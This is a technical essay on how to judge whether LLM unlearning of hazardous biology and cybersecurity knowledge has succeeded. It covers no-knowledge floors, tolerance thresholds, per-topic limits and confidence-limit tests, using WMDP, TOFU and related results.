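The strongest evidence that these models lack the knowledge comes from attempts to teach it to them. O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on the WMDP-Bio forget papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far longer than models with safeguards added after training, which earlier work had usually broken within a few hundred steps. Learning a subject from scratch takes much more text than recovering it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and the filtered models could still use hazardous information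 supplied in the prompt.

Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model for comparison, scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces, as RMU does. It gave slightly lower multiple-choice scores than filtering did, so a rule that lower is better would favor it. But further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking while the filtered models' scores stayed the same, which shows that the circuit-broken model still had the knowledge despite its lower score.

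After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2%, about nine points below the strongly filtered model. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but Zephyr-7B does better on MMLU, so one would expect it to be better at exploiting cues and ruling out options. Its low score suggests that RMU damaged its ability to handle questions on the subject, as does its drop in textbook virology. The near-chance score may therefore mean that RMU went too far, rather than that it fell slightly short of complete removal.

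### GRAM: removable knowledge

Filtering produces a model with a fixed gap in its knowledge, so a developer who wants a different gap has to train again. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method that needs less training, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds a group of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, only the virology neurons change, and the general weights stay frozen. Deleting those neurons afterwards should remove the model's knowledge of virology. With four subjects, one training run yields 16 versions of the model.

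The researchers compared these versions with models trained on filtered data rather than with a chance level, because they measured how well each model predicts the next token of a text, and that measure has no equivalent of 1/k. In a realistic mix of web text, code and scientific papers, deleting a module removed the corresponding ability about as well as never training on the subject. The deletion also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, whereas a conventional unlearning method only suppressed the knowledge. GRAM did about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

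Anthropic calls the work on GRAM preliminary and has not used it in any of its production models. Without results on downstream tasks, we don't know whether a GRAM model with its virology module deleted would score 40% on WMDP-Bio, as the filtered models do. GRAM also can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way.

### Which material is the model supposed to lack?

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out a whole topic, whereas unlearning from WMDP's forget texts removes a particular collection of documents, and the two can have very different floors. *SHRED*'s word search, which bears on this difference, found a match rate of 46.1% for cybersecurity, but a closer look at five of the matches suggests that even this is much too high.

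Only one of the five matches was real. For that question, the texts showed how to type a similar command in the same hacking tool. In another, the word "special" in an answer about passwords matched "specially" in a document about the memory of Android phones. A third question asked for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out rather than recall from a document. From this, *SHRED* estimates that a model could learn the answers to 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions from the texts.

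Five matches are too few to support such a narrow range, and they were the first five in the list, not a random sample. One success in five is consistent with a true rate from below 1% to about 70%. Using the observed rate of one in five gives 9% of the questions (a fifth of 46.1%), which is outside the range.

Zephyr-7B scored 44.0% on WMDP-Cyber before unlearning. If it had learned the answers to 15% of the questions from the documents to be deleted, and a model retrained without them had to guess on all of those questions, accuracy would fall by at most 11 points, to about 33%. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score to 28.2%, which would be too low if the goal were to delete the documents. If the goal were to remove the ability to attack computers, whatever its source, 33% would be too high, and the right comparison would be a model that had never read about the subject anywhere.

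### The validity gate

Khan and colleagues check each benchmark before they unlearn anything, because a floor is of little use if the original model barely scores above it. The original model must beat the retrained reference by at least 15 percentage points on the forget set, which is roughly three standard errors with 100 questions. The two models' accuracies on the retain set may differ by at most three percentage points, and no forget question may have a duplicate in the retain set. The researchers also test the scoring rule and the training code.

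MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark of facts about fictitious people, failed. The original model answered 18.9% of the forget questions correctly and the reference 6.2%, a gap of 12.7 points. The 25% chance level for four-option questions almost certainly doesn't apply here. Khan and colleagues describe their main tests as multiple choice, but when they examine the scoring of MLLMU-Bench, they treat it as a set of free-text questions about who a person is. The scores fit that format much better. With four options, a blind guesser would get six or fewer of 100 questions right less than once in a million attempts, and there is no reason to expect the reference to do worse than guessing. When the model has to supply a name itself, guessing would score close to zero.

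The original model's 18.9% was low because it had hardly learned the material. Khan and colleagues trained another pair of models much harder on a smaller set of the biographies. The one that had seen the forget set named the right person 62.2% of the time, and the reference model never did. With the weaker training, all unlearning methods must be ranked within a 12.7-point range, and sampling error on 100 questions is about as large as the differences between them. The 15-point limit is a choice, and MLLMU-Bench would have passed with a limit of 12.

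*SHRED* includes a similar case in its results rather than excluding it. On passages from Project Gutenberg, the original model's continuations overlapped with the true text by 0.197 and the retrained model's by 0.169. This gap of 0.028 leaves hardly any room for an unlearning method to show an effect.

Errors in the data or the scoring can also distort the floor. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each one with the options in a different order. If a researcher splits the rows at random, about half of the forget questions also appear in the retain set, so the "retrained" model was trained on them and its score is too high to serve as a floor. A careless scoring rule can completely hide the gap between models that learned the material and models that didn't. One common rule accepts any reply that contains the correct letter. Under this rule, an untrained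 model scored 87% when the prompt left out the options, and 84% when Khan and colleagues deliberately marked a wrong letter as correct.

Comparison with the retrained model helps interpret other measurements too. Khan and colleagues took the forget questions that unlearned models got wrong and asked them again with the options in other orders. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the unlearned models got 25% of these right in every new order. The retrained model got only 6%, so leftover knowledge is the likely explanation. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%, which showed no sign of leftover knowledge.

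### Estimating the floor without retraining

Each of the models in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days to pretrain on 128 high-end graphics processors, and those models are small. Most people who test unlearning can't afford even that. They can still estimate the floor:

1. Define the material the model should lack, and fix the questions, the prompt and the scoring rule.
2. Measure the cues. Score the rules "always pick the most common letter" and "always pick the longest option", then give a model the options without the questions. These scores show how far cues could raise the floor, but an ignorant model may not exploit them fully. The longest-option rule gets 46% on WMDP-Bio, and the filtered models got about 40%.
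3. Find a model that never learned the material. If the model acquired it in fine-tuning, repeating only the fine-tuning without it is cheap, and Khan and colleagues did this on a single consumer graphics card. If it came from pretraining, use a model with filtered training data. O'Brien and colleagues have published theirs.
4. Match the general ability. A stronger model can rule out more options, so the comparison model should do about as well as the unlearned one on unrelated subjects. If none does, test several of different strengths and see how the floor changes.
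5. If no ignorant model exists, write new questions in the same style about invented facts and put them to the original model. Its score shows what style and guessing are worth. This estimate is probably too low, because permitted knowledge is no help with invented facts. The options-only score of a well-informed model tends to err in the other direction.
6. Check that the comparison model really is ignorant, for instance by seeing how slowly it learns the material, and report the floor as a range.

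For an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model on WMDP-Bio, this gives a floor of roughly 40% on all questions, 34% or 35% on the robust ones, and 25% when the answers are scored separately. With 1,273 questions, sampling error alone is about 2.7 points either way at 95% confidence, and the choice of comparison model probably adds more. Any allowance for retained knowledge should be added to this floor, not to 1/k.

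## Choosing how far above chance is still acceptable

If a developer could delete one fact from a model without affecting anything else, the passing score would be the no-knowledge floor. Approximate methods can't do this, because the weights that hold unwanted knowledge are also used for permitted knowledge. For example, Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, calculated the weight change that would make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France and compared it with the changes for other facts. By their measure, the change for Paris also makes the model unlearn that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly.

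Lowering the forget-set score tends to lower other scores too. The sufficiency threshold, the highest forget-set accuracy that counts as successful unlearning, therefore has to be somewhat above chance.

### What the last few points cost

RMU lowers accuracy most in the subjects closest to its targets. Zephyr-7B lost nearly all its above-chance accuracy on MMLU's virology questions and 20 points in computer security. The two larger models that Li and colleagues tested did no better in computer security, where Yi-34B fell from 84% to 46% and Mixtral-8x7B from 80% to 58%. In virology, Yi-34B fell from 57.2% to 22.3%, slightly below chance, and Mixtral from 50.0% to 34.3%. After unlearning, Mixtral had the highest scores on both virology and WMDP-Bio. This would be expected if the two kinds of knowledge share weights, but three models are too few to establish this.

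The damage to other knowledge also depends on the subject being unlearned. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove ordinary school and university subjects from Zephyr-7B. Unlearning law lowered its accuracy on law questions from 56.7% to 27.8%, but accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model should have kept, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Unlearning economics lowered accuracy on economics questions from 60.2% to 27.3%, while accuracy on econometrics, which the model should also have kept, fell by only about four points.

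Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 methods on the model Llama-3.1-8B. They measured how much accuracy the model lost on WMDP and on three neighbouring MMLU subjects (virology, college biology and computer security). The table shows the losses for six of the methods, as percentages of the original accuracy.

| Method | Loss on WMDP | Loss on neighbouring subjects |
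|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| NPO | 29.4 | 16.4 |
| SimNPO | 32.0 | 22.9 |
| RMU | 48.4 | 27.9 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 53.9 | 49.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1 | 57.4 |

Gradient ascent, which trains a model to assign lower probability to the forget texts, reached chance on WMDP but wrecked the model's general ability. If its 55.1% loss of accuracy corresponds to a final accuracy of 25%, then RMU ended at about 29% and its variant Adaptive-RMU at about 26%. Adaptive-RMU ended three points closer to chance, but its loss on neighbouring knowledge was 49%, compared with 28% for RMU. Because these are different methods, the comparison doesn't show what would happen if RMU were applied more strongly, but it does suggest that removing the last few points above chance can do the most damage to other knowledge.

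A target of exactly 25% can favour a model that has lost its general knowledge. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) ranks methods by how close their WMDP accuracy comes to 25%. RMU and NPO came closest on biology, both with 24.67%, but their MMLU accuracy had fallen from 57.72% to about 23%, so they had lost practically all the knowledge MMLU tests. The paper's own method scored 27.26% on biology and kept 56.52% on MMLU, yet it ranks behind both on forgetting. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy by only one point in Li and colleagues' tests, so its collapse here probably has to do with the settings. Still, an evaluator who accepted nothing above 25% would have rejected the only usable unlearned model in the comparison.

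### Turning a tolerance into a threshold

Suppose that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses. If it knows a share s of the questions and does as well on the rest as a model that never learned the material, its accuracy is

a = f + s(1 − f),

where f is the no-knowledge floor. Solving for s gives the share of known questions that a score implies:

s = (a − f)/(1 − f).

The tolerance t is the share of questions that a model may still know and nevertheless pass. Putting t in place of s gives the threshold:

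T = f + t(1 − f).

With a floor of 25%, a tolerance of 5% gives a threshold of 28.75%, and a tolerance of 10% gives 32.5%. Each extra percentage point of tolerance raises the threshold by 0.75 points, because the model would have guessed a quarter of the additional questions it covers correctly.

The same correction also works for the knowledge a model should keep. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) applies it to retained accuracy with a floor of 25%, sets negative values to zero, and multiplies the result by a forgetting score. The two ruined models in the null-space comparison would get a combined score of zero, no matter how close to chance they were on WMDP.

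Zephyr-7B scored 63.7% on WMDP-Bio before RMU, which implies that it could answer 51.6% of the questions without guessing. Its score of 31.2% afterwards implies that it could still answer 8.3%. It would pass with a tolerance of 10% and fail with one of 5%. The table gives the same calculation for all three of Li and colleagues' models, with a floor of 25%. The last column is the fall in accuracy as a share of the original distance from 25%. All figures are percentages.

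| Model and test | Accuracy after RMU | Known before | Known after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 31.2 | 51.6 | 8.3 | 84 |
| Yi-34B, biology | 30.7 | 67.1 | 7.6 | 89 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, biology | 34.0 | 66.4 | 12.0 | 82 |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 28.2 | 25.3 | 4.3 | 83 |
| Yi-34B, cybersecurity | 29.0 | 32.9 | 5.3 | 84 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, cybersecurity | 30.8 | 36.0 | 7.7 | 79 |

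With a tolerance of 5%, only Zephyr-7B on cybersecurity passes. With 10%, every result passes except Mixtral on biology. Li and colleagues could reasonably describe these results as near random, but whether most of them pass depends on the tolerance, which nobody had set.

Whether a model passes depends just as much on the floor. Suppose, for illustration, that an ignorant model would score 32% on WMDP-Bio. A tolerance of 5% then gives a threshold of 35.4%, and Zephyr-7B, which failed before, now passes. The estimated share of questions it knows is −1.2%. With a floor of 40%, roughly what the models pretrained on filtered data reached, the estimate would be −14.7%. The true share can't be negative, so a result well below zero means that the floor is too high for this model, or that the model is avoiding right answers or can no longer use clues that an ignorant model would use.

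Something similar happened with a real result. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a method, LIRA, that lowered the accuracy of the model Gemma 2 9B on WMDP-Cyber from 58% to 37%. With a floor of 25%, the model would still know 16% of the answers. But human raters looked at 128 of the questions and judged that 20 of them don't test dangerous knowledge. If the model still gets 58% of those 20 right and guesses on the other 108, it should score

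(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128 ≈ 30%.

The paper calls this estimate conservative because the harmless questions tend to be more basic, so the model may do better on them. If the model got all 20 right, the expected score would be 37%, its actual score. Depending on the floor, the same 37% can therefore mean that the model still knows 16% of the dangerous material, about 10%, or almost none. Each of these floors is defensible, which is a good reason to choose one before seeing the score.

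### Where the tolerance comes from

The formula requires a tolerance but doesn't supply one. Researchers have mostly set their cut-offs in other ways, each of which implies a tolerance they may not have intended.

An evaluator could allow a fixed margin above chance, such as five points. This is easy to state and check, but it assumes that a model without the knowledge would score 1/k on questions with k options. The same margin also allows different amounts of retained knowledge on different tests. If the model guesses whenever it lacks the answer, five points above chance corresponds to retaining 6.7% of the answers on four-option questions and 10% on two-option questions. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) treats "an accuracy close to 0.25" as success but doesn't specify a margin.

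A model that knew little to begin with can pass without any unlearning. GPT-NeoX-20B scores 26% on MMLU under the letter-based scoring rules and 33.3% when scored on complete answers. The first score would pass, which would count as forgetting all 57 subjects, and the second would fail. A developer who may choose the scoring rule after seeing both results can pick the one that passes.

**A share of the original gap.** This rule asks how much of the distance between the original score a₀ and the floor the method has covered:

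G = (a₀ − a)/(a₀ − f).

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) measures progress for Zephyr-7B on WMDP-Cyber as the fraction of the gap closed between the original model's accuracy and a retrained model's, using 25% as a stand-in for the latter. The original accuracy was 44.0%. Unlearning that lowered it to 28.9% got a progress score of 0.795, and unlearning that lowered it to 26.0% got 0.949. According to the paper, an actual retrained model would probably have an accuracy of 25% or more, so the true progress may be larger.

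The gap closed, G, measures improvement and is a poor guide to how much knowledge remains. In the known-or-guessed formula, 1 − G is the known share after unlearning divided by the known share before it, so a model that started with more knowledge can keep more and still get the same G. Yi-34B closed 89% of its gap in biology and had an implied known share of 7.6% afterward, while Zephyr-7B closed 83% of its gap in cybersecurity and had an implied known share of 4.3%. A threshold of 85% would pass Yi-34B and fail Zephyr-7B, even though Yi-34B's remaining share was larger. A developer could also inflate G by first training the model on the forbidden material, which raises a₀, and then removing it.

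At the other extreme, a model that starts near the floor has hardly any gap to close, so random variation of a point or two in accuracy changes G a lot. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for tools that split a model's activations into more interpretable parts, had this problem with the small model Gemma-2-2B, which scored well enough for a meaningful measurement on only one of the existing unlearning test sets.

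Another option is to use a retrained or filtered model's score as the baseline and limit how far from it an unlearned model's score may be. *SHRED* does this explicitly in its main results table, which counts forgetting as a real success if the forget score is between 0.3 and 1.5 times the retrained model's and general ability is at least 0.6 times the retrained model's. The lower limit on the forget score is sensible because it catches models that have forgotten too much.

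The multipliers are harder to defend. On the Project Gutenberg passages, the retrained model scored 0.169, which puts the upper limit at 0.254. The original model scored 0.197, so it would have passed before any unlearning.

*SHRED* uses these scores to measure memorised text and answers, not multiple-choice accuracy, and its multipliers would work badly on a multiple-choice test. With a reference at 25%, they would accept anything from 7.5% to 37.5%. A score of 37.5% implies that the model has retained 16.7% of the answers, while 7.5% is so far below chance that the model would have to be avoiding correct answers. For multiple-choice tests, it is better to add a tolerance to the reference score, as the threshold formula does. Whoever picks the reference can still influence the result, because a reference that has learned some of the target material, or is more capable, will score higher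 and raise the passing threshold.

Some researchers cap the damage to retained abilities and accept the lowest forget-set score they can reach within that cap, whatever it is. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports the strongest unlearning on WMDP-Bio among runs that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99, which presumably means 99% of the original performance. Sondej and Yang stop unlearning once the model's loss on Wikipedia text (how badly it predicts the next token) exceeds 100.1% of its initial value. They chose such a tight limit because further training usually reversed unlearning that continued beyond it.

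This kind of cap produces a different threshold for every method. Within Sondej and Yang's limit, none of the competing methods could lower accuracy by more than one percentage point, so Sondej and Yang raised the limit to 103% for those methods. In the WMDP-Cyber comparison in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025), every method kept its MMLU score above 99. RMU still scored 88.00 on the forget set, while the paper's own method scored 26.74. (Both scales seem to count only questions that the original model answered correctly.) If 88 is the lowest score RMU can reach within the cap, 88 would be its passing score, even though it has removed very little.

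Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write the same idea as a condition on the average loss R over the retain set,

|R(after) − R(before)| ≤ ε,

where ε can be any number from zero up. Everything depends on ε and on the contents of the retain set. A developer can make a destructive method look harmless by measuring the damage on text that has nothing to do with the target. Loss on Wikipedia articles or accuracy over all of MMLU would barely register that a model has lost its virology.

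Researchers can also choose the cap based on the result it is supposed to constrain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) sets a separate limit for each method so that accuracy comes close to 25% while MMLU stays reasonable. This is a fair way to bring several methods to a similar level of forgetting before comparing them on something else, but it is not evidence that 25% was the right level.

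For a safety claim, the tolerance can be based on how much an attacker could do with the knowledge that remains. This requires estimating how much real assistance a given share of test questions represents, which depends heavily on which knowledge remains. Suppose an attack requires three particular facts and the model retains 10% of all such facts. The model can supply all three in about one case in a thousand if the retained facts are scattered at random, but every time if the three belong to a single topic that survived unlearning.

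Li and colleagues suggest a more modest use for a cut-off on WMDP. Models that score above it would get a fuller examination, for instance by biosecurity experts who try to get dangerous help out of them. They don't name a number. A cut-off used this way can be strict, since a false alarm only takes up some experts' time, but a threshold for declaring a model safe needs much stronger justification.

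Of the five tolerances, the one based on harm is the hardest to calculate. It is also the easiest to manipulate, because a developer who wants to release a model can always assume a little less harm. But it is the only one based on the reason for removing the knowledge. The cap on damage is a separate test of whether a model that passes is still worth using. If no setting of a method satisfies both limits, the method isn't good enough for the purpose, and raising the tolerance until something passes would only hide that.

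These papers share no standard for how far above chance is acceptable, and their limits apply to different measures. Some apply to WMDP accuracy, others to a ratio with a retrained model, to MMLU, or to the loss on Wikipedia text. Most of them also serve to rank methods against each other, and a limit that works for ranking doesn't necessarily show whether the best method is good enough.

### Answers that a model neither knows nor guesses

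The formula treats every question as either known or guessed, but real knowledge is often partial. A model that can rule out two wrong options on every question scores 50% without knowing any of the answers, yet with a floor of 25% the formula gives an estimate that it knows a third of them.

Whether this is a failure of unlearning depends on how the model rules out the options. If it uses ordinary biology that it is allowed to keep, a model with the same general ability but without the forbidden knowledge would rule them out too, and the floor should be 50%. If it uses the forbidden material, it has kept something useful, since much of what an attacker needs to know may be which approaches don't work. The score alone can't separate the two cases, but comparing it with another model's score can, at least roughly.

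Confident wrong answers cause the opposite error, making the formula underestimate how much the model has retained. Suppose a model has retained the answers to 20% of the questions, confidently picks a wrong option on another 20%, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 35%, but the formula puts the retained share at 13.3%. Unlearning could easily create this mixture if it trains the model to avoid some correct answers but leaves others intact.

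The formula also assumes that the questions a model can still answer from retained knowledge are as easy to guess as the rest. On WMDP-Bio, the strongly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* got 49.1% of the questions with shortcuts right, but only 34.7% of the robust ones. Retained knowledge of a shortcut question therefore raises the expected score by only about half a correct answer, compared with about two thirds for a robust question. If a model's retained knowledge is mostly of shortcut questions, the formula will underestimate how much it has retained. Calculating s separately for the two groups, each with its own floor, avoids this.

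*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) keeps only the questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the options, and reports how many of these the modified model still gets right. This filter removes nearly all of the original model's lucky guesses but not the modified model's, so a blind guesser would still score about 25%. It also keeps questions that the original model answered correctly for a superficial reason, such as picking the longest option, because reordering the options doesn't change their length.

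### Thresholds for each topic

A 5% tolerance on WMDP-Bio is less strict than it sounds, because it amounts to 64 of the 1,273 questions. Those 64 could be spread across biology or be all the test's questions about one dangerous technique.

WMDP-Bio has six categories. One of them, with 135 questions, covers ways of expanding access to pathogens, including how people get around controls on synthetic DNA. Suppose an unlearned model can still answer 64 of those questions and guesses on everything else. It will score about 61% on that category and 25% on each of the others. Its overall accuracy will be 28.75%, just low enough to pass.

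Some categories elsewhere in the benchmark have fewer questions than a 5% tolerance allows. In WMDP-Cyber, 5% is 99 questions, and the category on reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker gathers information about a target, has only 20. In WMDP-Chem, 5% is about 20 questions, and the category on getting materials past detection has 15.

The remedy is to give each topic j its own floor and tolerance,

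T_j = f_j + t_j(1 − f_j),

and to pass a model only if it meets every one of these thresholds. With a floor of 25% and a tolerance of 5%, the model above could get at most 38 of the 135 access questions right. It gets about 82, so it fails clearly. The drawback is that small topics make the result depend more on luck. On the 20 reconnaissance questions, a blind guesser would exceed a threshold of 28.75% about 38% of the time.

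Even combining just two subjects can hide a failure. Yang and colleagues, whose paper describes its combined WMDP score as a harmonic mean, also define it in an appendix as a root mean square,

√((b² + c²)/2),

where b and c are the accuracies in biology and cybersecurity. The difference is large. The model with 5% in biology and 45% in cybersecurity, which got 9% with the harmonic mean, gets 32% with the root mean square. The root mean square is the better choice for this purpose, because it gives more weight to the subject in which unlearning went worse. But a model with 25% in biology and 38% in cybersecurity also scores about 32%. It would pass a combined threshold of 32.5%, although its cybersecurity result implies that it still knows 17% of the answers.

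Topics also differ in how much harm they could do, and an evaluator can take account of this with weights. If topic j has n_j questions, a severity weight w_j and an implied known share s_j, the weighted known share is

S = Σ w_j n_j s_j / Σ w_j n_j.

Suppose experts give a weight of 10 to each of the 64 questions on one topic and a weight of 1 to each of the other 1,209. A model that knows exactly those 64 answers has a known share of 5% without weights and 35% with them. A model that knows 64 answers spread over the less dangerous topics has a weighted share of 3.5%. With a tolerance of 5% on the weighted share, the first model fails and the second passes, which seems right.

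Some questions can also be given less weight. Li and colleagues classify 271 WMDP-Cyber questions as background knowledge, and the raters in the LIRA experiment would presumably have given their 20 harmless questions a weight of zero. Li and colleagues also argue that most cybersecurity knowledge is as useful to defenders as to attackers, while a model can lose some biological knowledge, such as the history of weapons programmes, without much harm to work on countermeasures. A strict tolerance would therefore hinder defensive work less in biology than in cybersecurity.

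Severity weights don't make separate topic limits unnecessary, because in a weighted average, near-chance scores on many topics can still offset a high score on a dangerous one. The weights are also expert judgments about questions that only approximate the real hazard. Two groups of experts could easily choose weights that differ several-fold, so it would be worth calculating the result with both sets to see whether the verdict changes.

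## Deciding whether a measured score meets the threshold

A threshold such as 32.5% is an upper limit on a model's true accuracy, the share it would get right of all the questions experts might write about a subject. An evaluator only sees the model's score on the questions in the test. A new set of questions of the same kind would produce a slightly different score, which could turn a pass into a fail. Repeating the same test doesn't reveal this variation, because the model normally gives the same letter probabilities for the same prompts.

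### Sampling error

If a model's true accuracy is p and the n questions are independent of each other, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

About 95% of scores lie within 1.96 standard errors of p. The table gives this range for a blind guesser on four-option questions, where p is 0.25.

| Number of questions | Example | Standard error (points) | Range of 95% of guessers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
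| 100 | a small forget set | 4.3 | 16.5% to 33.5% |
| 408 | WMDP-Chem | 2.1 | 20.8% to 29.2% |
| 1,273 | WMDP-Bio | 1.2 | 22.6% to 27.4% |
| 1,987 | WMDP-Cyber | 1.0 | 23.1% to 26.9% |

Halving the range takes four times as many questions.

### Why "not significantly different from chance" is the wrong rule

Passing every model whose score falls inside the guesser's range rewards developers for asking fewer questions. A significance test only shows whether the data are strong enough to rule out chance, and a small sample often isn't enough. With ten questions, any score from 0 to 5 is compatible with guessing. A model that knows a third of the answers and guesses the rest has a true accuracy of 50%, so it would pass this test 62% of the time. On the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio, it would have practically no chance of passing.

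Very large tests have the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference from chance becomes statistically significant. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measures whether language models can report on their own computations, notes this about its own set of more than 11,000 paired trials. On a test of 11,000 four-option questions, a score of 26% would differ significantly from 25%, though it implies that the model knows only about 1% of the answers.

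Medical researchers have often made the same mistake, claiming that two treatments work equally well merely because a test found no difference. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that aimed to show equivalence. Of these, 59 made this mistake, and only 23% used a suitable test with a limit set in advance. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* adds that a study can miss a difference because its sample is too small or because it can't detect a real difference. In unlearning, the second problem occurs when the original model had hardly learned the material, so Khan and colleagues require a clear gap between the original model and the retrained one before they test anything.

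### The upper-limit rule

The right test starts from the assumption that unlearning has failed and requires the data to overturn it. A model passes only if the upper confidence limit of its accuracy lies below the threshold T:

a + 1.645 × √(a(1 − a)/n) < T,

where a is the measured accuracy. The factor 1.645 gives a one-sided 95% limit, so a model whose true accuracy is exactly T has only about a 5% chance of passing. Asking fewer questions raises the upper limit and makes the test harder to pass.

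The rule comes from trials that must show a treatment is no worse than another by more than a chosen margin. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* states that, for a new diagnostic test, the upper confidence bound on how much worse it performs must be smaller than the margin. Equivalence trials set a limit on both sides. *Through the looking glass* explains that only an infinite sample could show that two treatments are exactly equal, so investigators choose a margin and check whether the whole confidence interval lies within it. They use this method to compare generic drugs with the originals. An evaluator of unlearning can add a lower limit in the same way, to catch models that score suspiciously far below chance.

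After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31.2% on WMDP-Bio. This is about five standard errors above chance, so the model is clearly not just guessing, but whether it passes depends on the threshold. The standard error at 31.2% is 1.3 points, which puts the upper limit at 33.3%. The model passes if the threshold is 35%, because the upper limit is below it. With a floor of 25% and a tolerance of 10%, the threshold is 32.5%, and the model fails because the upper limit is above it, even though the score itself is below it.

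The table gives one-sided 95% limits for all of Li and colleagues' results, in per cent.

| Model and test | Score after RMU | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, biology | 31.2 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| Yi-34B, biology | 30.7 | 28.6 | 32.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, biology | 34.0 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Zephyr-7B, cybersecurity | 28.2 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
| Yi-34B, cybersecurity | 29.0 | 27.3 | 30.7 |
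| Mixtral-8x7B, cybersecurity | 30.8 | 29.1 | 32.5 |

At a threshold of 32.5%, five of the six scores are low enough, but only the cybersecurity scores of Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B pass under the upper-limit rule. Mixtral's cybersecurity score misses by less than a hundredth of a point and would have passed with one fewer correct answer. No score passes at 28.75%, the threshold for a tolerance of 5%.

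A model can fail to pass without being shown to exceed the threshold. With a threshold of 28.75%, Zephyr-7B clearly exceeds it in biology, because even the model's lower limit is higher. With a threshold of 32.5%, the result is undecided, because the threshold lies between the model's lower and upper limits. Neither result shows that unlearning succeeded, but testing on more questions may be enough to settle the undecided one, whereas a model that clearly exceeds the threshold needs more unlearning.

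Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) report an undecided result in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They made image classifiers forget one class at a time and measured how often they could still recover the class from the model's internal features. They compared unlearning that changes only selected weights with unlearning that changes all of them, and decided beforehand to treat differences within five percentage points as equivalent. On CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, the recovery rates were 93.2% and 93.6%, which the test confirmed as equivalent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, they were 25.5% and 27.4%. This difference is also well within five points, but the results varied too much between classes to establish either a difference or equivalence. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed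 about 40 forgotten classes instead of ten. They also note that equivalence tests of this kind appear to be new in unlearning research, where authors usually judge similarity by eye.

### Setting the threshold before the test

The 5% error rate holds only for a threshold chosen in advance. A developer who sees an upper limit of 33.3% and then sets the threshold at 34% has not tested anything. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something substantive, such as a known level of noise, rather than on a convenient round number. Habbati and colleagues based their five-point margin on the variation between training runs, which was about three to four points.

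As *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) argues, a formal guarantee about a margin is worth little if nobody can defend the margin. One way around this is to report the strictest threshold the data would support and let readers compare it with their own. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* does this for its distance from chance. For Zephyr-7B in biology, the strictest supported threshold is 33.3% accuracy, or 8.3 points above chance.

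*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports similar limits but warns that they exclude larger effects without establishing equivalence. One of its comparisons, with 33 observations, had an estimated effect of just −0.08 standard deviations but could only exclude effects of 0.43 or more, so the paper counts the result as inconclusive.

### How many questions a test needs

Even a perfect guesser can fail the upper-limit rule by guessing too well. To give a model with true accuracy a an 80% chance of passing at threshold T, the test needs about

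n = [(1.645√(T(1 − T)) + 0.842√(a(1 − a)))/(T − a)]²

questions. For a guesser and a threshold of 28.75%, this comes to about 875. At 32.5%, about 230 are enough, but at 26.5%, which allows the model to know only 2% of the answers, the test would need about 5,300. The whole of WMDP has 3,668.

These figures are for a model that retains none of the answers. A model that retains 2% of them is well within the 5% tolerance, but its true accuracy is 26.5%, so the test would need about 2,460 questions to give it the same chance of passing at 28.75%.

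WMDP-Bio is therefore large enough for a 28.75% threshold, but WMDP-Chem isn't, because a guesser would pass only about half the time on its 408 questions. A guesser would pass even less often on a small topic. On the 20 reconnaissance questions in WMDP-Cyber, a model would have to get three or fewer right to pass at 28.75%, which a guesser does about 23% of the time. An evaluator who wants a separate verdict on such a topic has to write more questions or accept a higher threshold.

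### TOFU's forget quality

*TOFU*, one of the best-known unlearning benchmarks, uses a version of the wrong rule. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned models on all 200 authors, then tried to make the models forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them, with forget sets of 40, 200 or 400 questions. For comparison, they fine-tuned reference models on only the other authors.

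For each question, they calculate a truth ratio:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers)/(probability of a reworded correct answer),

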